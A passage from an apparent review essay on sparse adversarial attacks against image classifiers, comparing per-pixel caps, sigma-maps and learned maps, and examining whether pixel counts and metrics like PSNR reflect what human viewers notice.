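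The cap seems to limit each pixel's change without raising the number of pixels SparseFool needs, although the linear example suggests that the count should keep falling as the cap rises. One likely reason is that SparseFool minimises the L1 size of the change, not the number of pixels changed. On CIFAR-10, it changed 1.27% of the pixels when attacking a ResNet-18, while the one-pixel attack, allowed to add pixels until it succeeded, needed only 0.2%. A cap should raise the count less for an attack that changes more pixels than necessary than for one that already changes as few as it can.

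The evidence that the cap hides the changes is a set of example pictures, some of which show changes of at most 10 levels next to uncapped versions. A cap of 25 levels is less likely to hide changes. It is about eight times Chou and Li's threshold for an even mid-grey area, though slightly below the 31 levels at which half of Sen and colleagues' participants had noticed 96 scattered pixels in the panda picture.

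*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* presents an attack that builds in a cap from the start. The program minimises the classifier's score for the wrong answer it is after, expressed as a loss, plus a penalty for every changed value:

$$\min_{\delta}\; f(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.05$$

The loss $f$ is low when the classifier gives the wrong label. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing each additional value.

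1. It starts with $\lambda$ so high that changing anything costs more than it gains.
2. It lowers $\lambda$ in stages, and each stage begins from the previous solution. At most a set number of new values may join at each stage, so the count can't suddenly jump.
3. If the average change is well below the cap, the program works the values it already has harder before it admits many more.

The third step is designed to push changes towards the cap. Changed values moved by about 0.042 on average, or 85% of the cap.

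On ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, the attack changed an average of 387 channel values when any wrong label would do, and 2,706 when the label had to be a chosen one. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 72 and 165. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed 48 pixels on ImageNet photographs of the same size when any wrong label would do. The 387 values lie in at least 129 pixels, so the cap of 13 levels seems to have required changing at least two and a half times as many pixels, though the comparison is rough because the two attacks were tested on different photographs.

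The evidence for invisibility is weaker than the title suggests. The paper calls the cap the "invisible threshold" and justifies its value of 0.05 as a relatively small number on a scale from 0 to 1. It shows sample pictures with maps of the altered positions, but no experiment with viewers supports the name. The cap equals about 13 levels out of 255, which is above Chou and Li's threshold for any even area except a very dark one.

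*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2025) chooses which channel values to change and how much to change them at the same time. It multiplies two tables, one holding the proposed change to each channel value, within the cap, and the other a soft mask that gives each value a number between 0 and 1. The sum of the mask is also limited. The program updates both tables with the Frank-Wolfe method, which at each step finds the best point within the limits according to a linear approximation and moves part of the way there. The result always stays within both limits.

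The preprint *SAIF* (2022) reports success rates for three caps on the size of each change and a range of limits on the number of changed values. The table shows the smallest limits that worked against Inception V3 on ImageNet photographs when any wrong label counted as success.

| Cap (levels out of 255) | Values needed to fool the network on about 90% of photographs | Values needed to fool it on all of them |
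|---|---|---|
| 255 (none) | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Tightening the cap on each pixel's change from 100 levels to 10 multiplied the number of changed values by 10 to 15. With a cap of 10 levels and a limit of 1,000 changed values, the capped version of SparseFool succeeded on only 39% of photographs. Its 100% success rate under any cap therefore depended on being allowed to change any number of values.

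Again, the evidence consists of pictures. Imtiaz and colleagues describe their altered images as virtually identical to the originals, even in examples with 600 changed values and no effective cap on the size of each change. This seems to conflict with Croce and Hein's finding that their uncapped changes were clearly visible. One possible explanation is that the soft mask scales many changes down, so they may be much smaller than the cap allows. Another is that the designers of an attack are poor judges of how visible it is. Viewers who had not seen the originals or the maps of changes might find the changes either more or less visible than the designers did.

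One of Imtiaz and colleagues' comparisons does agree with an experiment on people. With no limit on the number of changed pixels, their attack altered every pixel, and the result was noticeable even with a cap of 10 levels. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, the median participant noticed a change to every pixel of the panda picture at 9.5 levels. A cap alone doesn't make dense noise invisible, so limiting the number of changed pixels is also useful. Imtiaz and colleagues also tried a different loss function, which pushed more of the changes to the cap and made them easier to see. Two attacks with the same cap and the same limit on the number of changed pixels can therefore differ in visibility.

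### How much a cap costs an L1 attack

An attack that limits the total change can tolerate a cap more easily than one that limits the number of changed pixels. Shirian and colleagues added a cap to three existing attacks that limit the L1 size, leaving them otherwise unchanged. On the 0-to-1 scale, the L1 limit was 20 for ImageNet and 4 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels. A limit of 4 lets an attacker move four values across their whole range, or 64 values by 16 levels each.

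They tested each attack on six combinations of images and ordinary networks, which makes 18 settings. In each, they tried caps of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 levels and picked the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. It was 32 levels or less in all 18 settings and as low as 2 in some. At these caps:

- the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success;
- the median largest change fell by 80%;
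- the changes spread over nearly three times as many values, measured by effective support.

Effective support is the squared L1 size divided by the squared L2 size. It measures how many values account for most of the change, so a tiny change to another value barely raises it. The 4 by 4 image with one pixel moved by 0.8 and another by 0.6 has an effective support of 1.4² / 1² = 1.96, or about two pixels. Spreading the same total change evenly over all sixteen pixels gives an effective support of 1.4² / 0.35² = 16.

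The cap made little difference here, though it forced SAIF to change many more values, because an L1 limit restricts the total change and not the number of values changed. In a linear classifier, moving one value by 0.5 at a weight of 5 gains 2.5. Spreading that 0.5 over ten values with an average weight of 4.8 gains 2.4, which is almost as much. Measured by pixel count, however, the attack would have grown from one pixel to ten. The finding therefore shows that L1 attacks don't need bright specks, but not that attacks with very low pixel counts can do without them.

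Shirian and colleagues tested whether a capped attack looks less concentrated only because it changes the image less overall. They reran one of the uncapped attacks with its limit set to the total change that the capped version had used. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the cap lowered the median largest change from 0.457 (117 levels) to 0.016 (4 levels) and raised effective support from 215 values to 1,770. The total change was about the same in both attacks, so the cap had redistributed it.

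An attack has to enforce the cap during its search. If it first finds an uncapped perturbation and then trims the large changes, most of the effect disappears. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16 levels, one attack succeeded 92% of the time when it searched within the cap, but only 4% when its changes were trimmed afterwards. SparseFool's predecessor failed for the same reason when its changes were clipped to the valid range.

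The capped attack did better than the uncapped one in two settings. For example, one attack on the network ViT-B/16 succeeded on 63.5% of photographs without a cap and 67.3% with a cap of 4 levels. Any change that fits under the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect search would do at least as well uncapped. Shirian and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited number of search steps. In a separate test, running the search five times halved a similar gap.

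Results were less predictable for networks with some protection against attacks. Against a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel, one of the attacks lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. Large changes to individual pixels may therefore matter more against a defended network.

Shirian and colleagues also measured two perceptual metrics on ImageNet, LPIPS and DISTS, which pass the original and altered images through a neural network and compare its internal responses. With a cap of 4 levels, one attack's median LPIPS score fell by 68% and its DISTS score by 62%. They didn't test people, so they claim only that measured distortion is lower, not that people can't see the changes. Chou and Li's model gives some reason to expect that people would miss the changes at 4 levels, which is close to the model's lowest threshold. At 32 levels, the loosest cap in the 18 settings,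 the model predicts that almost any change would be visible.

### Norms between L1 and L2

Besides capping how far each value may move, an attacker can penalize large changes. Under the $\ell_p$ formula, a change of $\delta_i$ adds $|\delta_i|^p$ to the total before the final root. With $p = 1$, moving one value by 0.8 adds as much as moving sixteen values by 0.05 each. With $p = 2$, the sixteen small changes add a sixteenth as much as the single large one. With $p = 1.3$, they add 44% as much, so the preference for small changes is weaker than with $p = 2$.

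Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tried values of $p$ from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 on nine networks and four image collections. To make the attacks comparable, they set each attack's strength so that the network's accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. They scored how sparse and how smooth the perturbations were.

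They did not use the pixel count as their main measure of sparsity, because it counts tiny changes that they consider invisible. One of their two measures, the Hoyer measure, is based on the ratio of L1 to L2 size, like effective support, but is rescaled to run from 0 for a perfectly even change to 1 for a single changed value. For the 4 by 4 image, the two-pixel change scores 0.87 and the even change scores 0. To measure smoothness, they blurred the perturbation by various amounts and recorded how much it changed, since blurring alters a smooth pattern less than a scatter of dots. Their other two smoothness measures involve removing fine detail and predicting each pixel from its neighbours.

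The best balance between sparsity and smoothness came at $p$ around 1.3 for convolutional networks and mostly between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers. The perturbations were sparsest near $p = 1.3$, although one would expect them to be sparsest at $p = 1$. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to using one search method at exactly 1 and another above it. After they trained the networks on attacked images, attacks with $p$ near 1 had to alter almost the whole picture.

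The study involved no viewers, and its balance between sparsity and smoothness is based on the assumption that smoother perturbations are harder to see. Smoothness does remove isolated specks, but the eye pools light over a small region, so neighbouring pixels that all shift the same way can be easier to detect than scattered ones. The perturbation with the best balance of sparsity and smoothness is therefore not necessarily the least visible.

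### The same cap in foliage and in sky

Any single cap applies equally across an image, but the eye notices small changes more easily in some areas than in others. In a photograph of trees against a clear sky, for example, the leaves might have an average grey level of 90 and a largest local difference of 120, for which Chou and Li's formula gives a threshold of about 14 levels. The sky might have an average of 180 and almost no difference between neighbouring pixels, which gives a threshold of about 4. A change of 13 levels, the most the homotopy attack allows, would be just below the threshold in the leaves but about three times the threshold in the sky.

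Lowering the cap to 4 levels would make the changes in the sky invisible. But the leaves can hide changes more than three times that large, and under the lower cap the attack would need to change several times as many values to succeed. An attacker who uses one cap for the whole image has to choose between leaving visible specks in the smooth parts and changing many more pixels.

An attack that limits how far each pixel may move can still alter smooth areas such as the sky, because it searches only for pixels that influence the classifier. Maps of the pixels altered by the homotopy attack show that it sometimes picks pixels outside the main object, where backgrounds are often smooth. Imtiaz and colleagues found their own changes slightly noticeable on a plain beige couch and negligible in photographs without such areas, so how visible their attack appeared depended partly on the photographs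 they chose.

A uniform cap also ignores colour. It lets each channel of a pixel move as far when all three change as when only red does, although Sen and colleagues' participants noticed changes to all three channels much sooner.

A limit that varies across the picture could be tighter in smooth areas such as sky and looser in textured areas such as leaves. Croce and Hein's sigma-map sets such a limit and also keeps changes away from horizontal and vertical edges.

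## Can a sparse perturbation be hidden where the image already varies?

A change of 13 levels shows in a clear sky but can disappear among leaves, so an attacker has good reason to alter the leaves instead. Several attacks do this automatically by calculating how much the image varies around each pixel and allowing larger changes where it varies more. The best-known rule for this is the sigma-map of Croce and Hein. The changes are hard to find in their sample pictures, but the attack has to alter many more pixels than one without these limits, and it fails on many more images.

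### Dividing each change by the local variation

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, argue that a perturbation is harder to see where the image already varies. They alter one photograph in two ways, each time changing ten pixels by the same amount. The changes are hard to find on a cluttered desk but easy to see on a black bag lying on the floor.

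To turn this into a measure, they calculate the standard deviation, $\mathrm{SD}(x_i)$, of the values in a small square around each pixel, for example the pixel and its eight neighbours. They then divide the size of each change by the variation around it and add up the results:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{\mathrm{SD}(x_i)}$$

Changing a pixel by 0.1 adds 0.5 to this score where the standard deviation is 0.2, and adds 5 where it is only 0.02.

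The attack chooses pixels in the same way. In each round, it estimates how much changing each pixel would widen the gap between the target label's probability and the highest probability of any other label. It multiplies each estimate by the local standard deviation and changes the 20 pixels with the highest products by 0.01 each. A pixel reaches an extreme value only if the attack picks it many times. The attack doesn't limit the total number of pixels it changes, so the perturbation may not be sparse.

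On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the network with an average score of 51.98, compared with 92.25 for the saliency-map attack. On MNIST, the averages were 44.78 and 80.34. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the score reflects what people see, since the saliency-map images also looked worst to them. But an attack that picks pixels by this score should get low scores whether or not the score matches human vision. Their evaluation with "human perception" consists only of sample pictures. They also say that changes scoring below 70 attract little attention, but explain only that they determined this threshold empirically.

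Another weakness of the standard deviation over a square is that it doesn't distinguish a clean edge from a texture. Suppose a vertical edge separates a dark area at 0.1 from a bright one at 0.9, and a pixel lies just on the dark side. Six of the nine values in its square are 0.1 and three are 0.9, so the standard deviation is 0.38, close to the maximum of 0.5. By this score, the edge is one of the best hiding places in the picture, although a speck on a clean outline is easy to see.

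### How the sigma-map works

Croce and Hein wanted to avoid changes along exactly horizontal or vertical edges, and to change a pixel's brightness without altering its colour much. Their map, built in three steps, sets a separate limit on the change to each channel of every pixel.

1. Take the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and calculate the standard deviation of the three values, $\sigma^{(x)}$.
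2. Do the same for the pixel and its neighbours above and below, which gives $\sigma^{(y)}$.
3. Take the square root of the smaller one:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\min\{\sigma^{(x)}, \sigma^{(y)}\}}$$

In a grey image, the attack may then change a pixel from $x$ to

$$y = x + \lambda\sigma, \qquad -\kappa \le \lambda \le \kappa$$

as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. The attacker sets $\kappa$ once for the whole image, and the attack chooses $\lambda$ separately for each pixel.

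For example, a pixel at 0.5 might have left and right neighbours at 0.3 and 0.7, and neighbours above and below at 0.4 and 0.6. The horizontal standard deviation is √(0.08/3) ≈ 0.163 and the vertical one is √(0.02/3) ≈ 0.082. The square root of the smaller is about 0.286. With $\kappa$ = 0.8, the pixel's value may change by up to 0.8 × 0.286 ≈ 0.23, or about 58 levels out of 255.

If the neighbours above and below were also 0.5, the vertical standard deviation would be zero, and so would the limit, however much the picture varied from left to right. The rule therefore prevents the attack from changing straight vertical or horizontal edges. Pixels along a vertical edge match the ones above and below them, so their vertical standard deviation is zero. Pixels along a horizontal edge match their left and right neighbours, so their horizontal standard deviation is zero. In a flat area both are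 zero, so the attack can't change those pixels either.

The square root enlarges small standard deviations proportionally more than large ones. Croce and Hein included it to give the attack more room while still ruling out changes in areas with no variation. The square root, a power of 0.5, also happens to be close to the masking curve that Legge and Foley measured, in which the threshold grew as the 0.6 power of the masker's contrast.

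Colour images follow a different rule. Each channel $j$ of a pixel changes in proportion to its own value:

$$y_j = (1 + \lambda\sigma_j)\,x_j, \qquad -\kappa \le \lambda \le \kappa$$

All three channels share the same $\lambda$, so they all rise or all fall. For example, an orange pixel might have red 0.8, green 0.4 and blue 0.2. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 in every channel and $\lambda$ is 0.4, each value grows by 10%, to 0.88, 0.44 and 0.22. The pixel gets brighter, but its saturation, which is one minus the ratio of the smallest channel to the largest, stays at 0.75. If $\sigma$ were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the three channels, the saturation would rise to 0.77, so the rule preserves colour only approximately.

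This prevents the red, green and magenta dots that unbounded attacks produce. It also puts nearly all of the change into brightness, where people see fine detail best. A rule that shifted the hue slightly and kept the brightness constant might hide single pixels better, but Croce and Hein did not try one.

### What the local limits cost the attacker

Croce and Hein compare three kinds of attack on one photograph. With no limit on magnitude, the attack changes only 0.04% of the pixels, but the changes are clearly visible. The other two attacks each change 2.7% of the pixels. The changes are still visible when every pixel has the same cap, but they are very hard to find when the attack uses the sigma-map. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 0.04% is about 20 pixels and 2.7% is about 1,350.

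The pair with equal pixel counts is more informative because it shows that where the changes fall matters as well as how many there are. The uniform cap failed in the samples because some pixels ended up a different colour from their neighbours and others lay on a plain background.

They adapted two search methods to the new limits. σ-CornerSearch works like CornerSearch but tries only two colours per pixel, the darkest and the brightest that the sigma-map permits. σ-PGD uses the network's gradients. At each step it moves the whole image in the direction that increases the classifier's error, then finds the nearest permitted colour for each pixel. It keeps the changes that bring the image closest to the result of that move, up to a set number of pixels, and resets the rest.

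The table shows how often ordinary networks, with no special protection, still gave the right answer on 500 test images.

| Attack | Limit on each pixel | CIFAR-10: pixels allowed | CIFAR-10: accuracy left | MNIST: pixels allowed | MNIST: accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | None | 10 | 2.2% | 15 | 9.2% |
| PGD, few-pixel version | None | 10 | 7.0% | 15 | 3.6% |
| σ-CornerSearch | Sigma-map | 100 | 52.4% | 50 | 80.4% |
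| σ-PGD | Sigma-map | 100 | 27.6% | 50 | 49.2% |

The CIFAR-10 network classified 88.4% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the MNIST network 99.2%. By changing ten pixels without bounds, an attacker could fool the CIFAR-10 network on nearly every picture. With locally bounded changes to a hundred pixels, a tenth of the image, the better attack still failed on more than a quarter of the pictures. The bounded attack was even less successful on MNIST, which makes sense because most of a digit image is flat black background, where the sigma-map allows no change.

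σ-PGD is the most successful attack, but in an appendix Croce and Hein find that its changes are more visible than those of σ-CornerSearch at the same $\kappa$. One reason they suggest is that σ-PGD always uses its full allowance of pixels, whereas σ-CornerSearch mostly uses only a few. Another is that σ-PGD can push neighbouring pixels of similar colour in opposite directions, which makes a small patch look rough. Lowering $\kappa$ from 0.4 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10 makes the changes less visible, but the attack then fails on more pictures. The 27.6% for σ-PGD therefore overstates what an attacker can do unseen, and the 52.4% for σ-CornerSearch may be closer.

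Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a test on people. The appendix has more pictures, including one where changed pixels along a straight edge are easy to see even though they are similar in colour to some neighbouring pixels. That picture supports the decision to freeze such edges, but it can't show how often viewers would miss the changes the sigma-map allows.

Defending against one kind of change also does little against the other. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on locally bounded attacks, which raised its accuracy under σ-PGD from 27.6% to 62.8% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 76.2%. Its accuracy against ten unbounded pixels was only 5.6%. A network trained on unbounded few-pixel attacks did better against ten unbounded pixels (46.0%) but worse against σ-PGD (34.6%).

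### A map learned from examples

Another attack replaces the formula with a neural network. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool: Distortion-Aware Sparse Adversarial Attack*, object that the sigma-map looks only at a pixel's immediate neighbours and ignores what the picture shows. (Their attack is unrelated to the one of the same name by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, who tested theirs on 60 people.)

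The method trains two networks against each other. The generator takes a photograph and gives each pixel a score $\rho$ between 0 and 1 for how visible a change there would be. The program adds random noise of up to 8 levels, scaled by $1 - \rho$, so that pixels with a high score receive almost none. The discriminator learns to distinguish the noisy photograph from the original. Scoring every pixel 1 would remove all the noise and make the two photographs identical, so the training also penalises high scores. The generator therefore learns to allow noise where the discriminator fails to detect it.

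The attack uses the resulting map to choose pixels, excluding the 30% with the highest scores and giving full weight to the 25% with the lowest. For the rest, the weight falls steadily as the score rises. In each round, the attack multiplies the gradient at each pixel by its weight, adds the best pixels to its selection and adjusts all the selected pixels together. Once the classifier is wrong, it drops pixels one at a time, starting with the one it changed least, as long as the classifier stays wrong.

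On 299 by 299 ImageNet photographs with a cap of 10 levels, the attack changed a median of 222.5 pixels with the learned map and 161 without it. When Dong and colleagues replaced the learned map with the sigma-map, the median rose to 301.5. Comparing the two maps by eye, they found that the learned map favours textured areas and the main object, while the sigma-map sets limits above zero in areas that are smooth but not perfectly even.

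Dong and colleagues tested invisibility with machine detectors instead of people, because they considered human eyes easy to fool. One of the detectors comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures. It detected 57.2% of the images altered with the sigma-map and 54.0% of those altered with the learned map, where guessing would give 50%. The difference is small, and the detector is a poor substitute for a human viewer. It detected 99.4% of the images in which a dense attack had changed values by a single level, which nobody would see, but only 74.4% of the images from SparseFool without a cap, whose changes Dong and colleagues call obvious to a human.

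The map was also learned from noise of at most 8 levels, but the attack can use it with no cap on how much a pixel value changes. In that setting the attack needed a median of only 27 pixels, but some values moved by the full 255 levels, which may be visible even where a shift of 8 levels is not.

In the same experiments, the few-pixel version of PGD fooled the network on 92.6% of the large photographs by changing 200 pixels. With the sigma-map, it needed to change 1,000 pixels to reach 91.0%, and its largest change was still about 114 levels. With both the sigma-map and a cap of 10 levels, it succeeded on only 73.6% of the photographs, even when it could change 80,000 of the 89,401 pixels.

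### Do people overlook changes in busy areas?

Two experiments have asked people to find changes that an attack had directed toward busy parts of a picture. Neither tested scattered pixels.

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, started from a dense attack, the Basic Iterative Method, which repeatedly changes every pixel slightly to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong label. They confined it to complicated areas by changing only pixels whose local entropy exceeded a threshold. To compute a pixel's local entropy, they sorted the grey values near it into bins, found the share $p$ of values in each bin and calculated $-\sum p \log p$. The result is zero if all the values fall in one bin, and high if many different values are about equally common.

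Thirty-five people compared pairs of images and answered "Identical" or "Different". Each of 80 ImageNet photographs appeared in three pairs, once with an identical copy, once with a version from the ordinary attack, and once with a version from the entropy-guided attack, for a total of 240 pairs. Each pair stayed on the screen for five seconds.

Participants called the two images identical more than half the time for the entropy-guided attack and less than half the time for the ordinary one. The gap was very large, about 2.3 standard deviations. Both attacks had to make the network at least 99% certain of the wrong label, so they were much stronger than needed just to cause an error. Hiding changes in busy areas clearly makes them harder to see, at least for dense noise.

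Participants in Göpfert and colleagues' study chose "Identical" significantly more often for truly identical pairs than for the entropy-guided ones, so they did notice some of the changes. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that people do not perceive the entropy-guided images as different from the originals. In their appendix, Göpfert and colleagues also mention faint traces around pronounced edges, which the sigma-map is meant to protect when they are horizontal or vertical.

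In the other experiment, from *IAP*, participants picked out 4.2% of the hidden patches and 94.5% of those from a comparison method. *IAP* uses the sigma-map directly. For each possible patch position, it multiplies how much each covered pixel matters to the classifier by roughly that pixel's $\sigma$, then adds up the results. It chooses the position with the highest total, where the classifier is sensitive and the picture is busy. While adjusting the patch, the attack changes all three channels of a pixel together, in proportion to $\sigma$ and the pixel's current value. It also keeps a sigma-map version of Luo and colleagues' score low.

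The comparison method could change each value by at most 16 levels, while the IAP patch had no cap. People still found the capped changes far more easily, which is good evidence for adapting changes to the image instead of applying one cap everywhere. Because IAP used both the patch's position and a colour rule, the experiment can't separate their effects.

An isolated pixel is harder to hide than a patch. The patch measured 84 by 84 pixels, or 14% of the image, so the attack could spread its changes over 7,056 pixels. Larger patches were both more effective and harder to see. A sparse attack changes far fewer pixels, so each has to change more. *IAP* also lists as a limitation that single pixels inside the patch can become unnaturally bright or dark next to their neighbours, which is the main danger for a scattered perturbation.

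*Hide and Seek* offers weaker support. Liu and colleagues found that noise was harder to notice in ImageNet photographs, which have complicated content, than in smaller pictures. Participants easily spotted most attacks on computer-drawn digits with clean backgrounds. But part of the difference probably comes from how large the pictures were displayed, as with the patches in that study.

### Where the sigma-map allows too much

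Chou and Li's model predicts the smallest visible change for each pixel. The table compares it with the sigma-map for the same surroundings, using the values of $\kappa$ from Croce and Hein's experiments (0.8 for grey images and 0.4 for colour). The table's values are in levels out of 255.

| Surroundings of the pixel | Grey rule allows | Colour rule allows | Chou and Li's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
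| Texture from the worked example | 58 | 15 | 12 |
| Vertical edge between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| The same edge at 45 degrees, bright side | 108 | 43 | 19 |
| Sky at level 180, pixel one level off its neighbours | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Sky at level 180 with grain of 3 levels | 22 | 8 | 4 |

The colour column assumes a grey pixel, with equal values in all three channels. The threshold in the first row assumes that the left-to-right difference is the largest. The thresholds are probably too low for a lone pixel at original size.

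Even so, the table suggests that the rule has some weak spots. It recognises an edge only if the edge is exactly horizontal or vertical. On a diagonal edge, a bright pixel has dark neighbours both beside and below it, so both standard deviations are large and the rule allows large changes. Yet viewers know how a clean diagonal outline should look as well as they know a vertical one. An attack could therefore leave visible specks along a sloping roof while avoiding the wall underneath. Similarly, a checked cloth varies in both directions, but its regular pattern hides changes less well than an irregular texture would.

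Sensor noise makes the limit too high in smooth areas. Even a photograph of the sky almost always has a little grain, and the square root turns this small variation into a much larger limit. In the table, grain of 3 levels lets the colour rule change a sky pixel by 8 levels, about twice the threshold. Dong and colleagues noticed this flaw when they compared the maps. Computing the sigma-map from a slightly blurred copy of the picture would remove much of the grain, but also some of the fine texture that hides changes well.

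The narrow window is partly justified. Masking works best when the background has detail about as fine as the change, and three pixels is about the right scale for detail that can hide a single pixel. But so small a window can't show whether the variation continues beyond it. A fleck of dust on a white wall varies from its neighbours in both directions, just as a pixel in gravel does, so the rule allows both to change. The change to the fleck would probably be easier to see, though, because the fleck is the only spot on the wall that already draws the eye.

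Zooming in can reveal a change that was hidden at the original size, but it doesn't alter the sigma-map. An enlarged pixel needs much less contrast to be seen, although the surrounding texture is enlarged too and still partly masks it. The attacker can reduce $\kappa$ to prepare for an inspector who zooms in, but must then change more pixels or accept more failures.

The map also treats each pixel separately, so neighbouring pixels that all become brighter can be visible together even if each stays within its own limit. It doesn't account for where people look either. Eyes have fine lashes and sharp changes of brightness, so the sigma-map is likely to allow large changes there, but participants in Sen and colleagues' study noticed changes around a cat's eyes much sooner than changes at random positions.

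## Is the pixel count a usable measure of visibility?

Croce and Hein compared attacks on one photograph. The attack that changed 0.04% of the pixels was easy to see, while the least visible one changed 2.7%, so a lower pixel count doesn't always mean a less visible change. A limit on the count also can't guarantee that a change is invisible, because a single pixel can be conspicuous. The count does help to compare changes that are otherwise alike, but real attacks rarely differ only in pixel count.

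### Same count, different visibility

The pixel count leaves out at least five things that affect whether people notice a change. Each row of the table shows two changes with the same L0 size.

| What the count leaves out | Harder to see | Easier to see |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | A sky pixel moves from level 180 to 181 | The same pixel moves from 180 to 0 |
| Colour | The blue value of a mid-grey pixel rises by 100 levels | Its green value rises by 100 levels |
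| Position | One white pixel in gravel | One white pixel on a plain grey wall |
| Clustering | Four faint pixels far apart | Four equally faint pixels in a 2 by 2 block |
| Image size | Ten white pixels in a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 | Ten white pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture enlarged to the same width |

The colour row comes from the usual conversion to grey, which weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114. The blue change therefore raises the pixel's brightness by about 11 levels and the green change by about 59.

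Ricco's law explains the clustering row. On the desktop monitor described earlier, one pixel covers about 2.2 square minutes of arc, and the eye pools light fully over about 6.8. A 2 by 2 block covers about 9, so by the limits Tuten and colleagues measured, it needs only about 30% of the contrast a lone pixel needs. Four pixels too faint to see when scattered can therefore become visible when they touch.

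Giving the count as a percentage doesn't solve the problem of image size. Changing 0.1% of the pixels means changing one pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture, 50 in a 224 by 224 photograph and 1,000 in a photograph of a million pixels.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, also object that the pixel count ignores how much each pixel changes. Their attack starts from a perturbation with a small L2 size and undoes the changes that matter least. On MNIST, keeping the changes small this way meant altering about 53% of the pixels. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that all pixel norms treat every pixel alike, although people pay more attention to edges and other salient regions. He concludes that no single norm accounts for how similar two images look.

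### The experiment behind the defence

The most explicit defence of the pixel count comes from Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. They developed a method for calculating how many pixels of an image can change, each to any value, before a network's answer changes. For AlexNet and one photograph, the number was two. In an appendix, they justify using L0, the pixel count, partly by saying that it is "good at approximating human visual perception".

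Their evidence is an experiment with 349 people. They report that nearly all participants recognised images with less than 5.61% of the pixels changed, and that 90% did so with less than 14.29% changed. These pixel limits correspond to 44 and 112 pixels for MNIST, and 57 and 146 for CIFAR-10.

The experiment by Papernot and colleagues doesn't support the claim, because it tested whether people could name a digit, not whether they saw a change.

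No experiment supports the CIFAR-10 figures of 57 and 146 pixels. Papernot and colleagues used only handwritten digits, and those figures are the same percentages applied to 1,024 pixels. Changing 57 pixels alters about one in 18, and if each takes an extreme colour, the picture will look speckled even if people can still tell what it shows.

The experiment is limited even as evidence about recognition, because it covers only changes that a program chose for their effect on a classifier. The hand-edited digits of Sharif and colleagues differed from the originals by about 35 pixels, within the 44-pixel limit, and almost always misled people.

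Ruan and colleagues also give reasons for studying L0 that don't depend on perception. An attacker who can only query a classifier may find it easier to change a few pixels than nearly all of them, and one pixel is sometimes enough. A guarantee against few-pixel changes is also useful because it covers conspicuous changes as well as hidden ones. These are good reasons to test classifiers against such changes, but they aren't evidence that the pixel count measures visibility.

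### When fewer pixels are harder to see

A weaker claim is more plausible. If two changes have the same magnitude, the same colours and the same kind of surroundings, the one with more pixels should be easier to notice, because it gives the viewer more chances. Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of noticing any one speck, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one of $k$ specks is then

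$$1 - 0.98^k$$

which is 18% for 10 specks, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100.

Pixel count can fail as a measure of visibility once the changed pixels fill an area. Sen and colleagues' participants noticed the changed square in the panda picture sooner than a change to the whole picture. But scattered specks that cover a fraction of a percent of an image are far from filling an area.

The greater difficulty is that attackers seldom hold magnitude and placement fixed. A cap reduces the magnitude and raises the count, and a sigma-map also moves the changes. For example, a user study in *GreedyPixel* used two attacks without a cap. BruSLe, an earlier attack, was set to change 50 pixels in each ImageNet photograph. The paper's own attack takes pixels one at a time and tries eight colour changes for each, with one classifier query per trial. It averaged 980 queries, so it changed at most about 120 pixels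 per photograph on average.

An attack that changes fewer pixels can be easier to see. Thirty participants picked out the altered images that they couldn't distinguish from the originals. They picked only 2 of the 50 photographs altered by the BruSLe attack, but 20 of the 50 altered by another attack, which probably changed more pixels. On CIFAR-10, they picked none of BruSLe's 50 images and 4 of the other attack's 50, although BruSLe changed only 10 pixels per image and the other attack changed up to about 40.

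The paper attributes the difference to placement. Its attack ranks pixels using a network trained to resist attacks, and such networks respond more to edges and textures than to plain backgrounds. The colours and magnitudes of the changes may also have differed, so the study can't isolate the effect of placement. The designers of the winning attack also ran the study, and they don't explain how they combined 30 people's answers into one count. Still, the gap of 18 photographs is large, and in both image collections it is the opposite of what the pixel counts would predict.

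### PSNR and the 88-pixel example

Researchers who want a better measure than a pixel norm usually use a perceptual metric. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, lists PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS among the usual choices and notes that such scores don't always match what people see.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the oldest of them and is only a rescaled L2 size. For an image with $n$ values between 0 and 1,

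$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{n}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

in decibels (dB), and a higher score means a smaller change.

A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of (8/255) × √268,203 ≈ 16.25. Flipping 88 pixels completely in all three channels, for example from black to white, changes 264 values by 1 each, so the L2 size is √264 ≈ 16.25. Both changes have a PSNR of about 30.1 dB.

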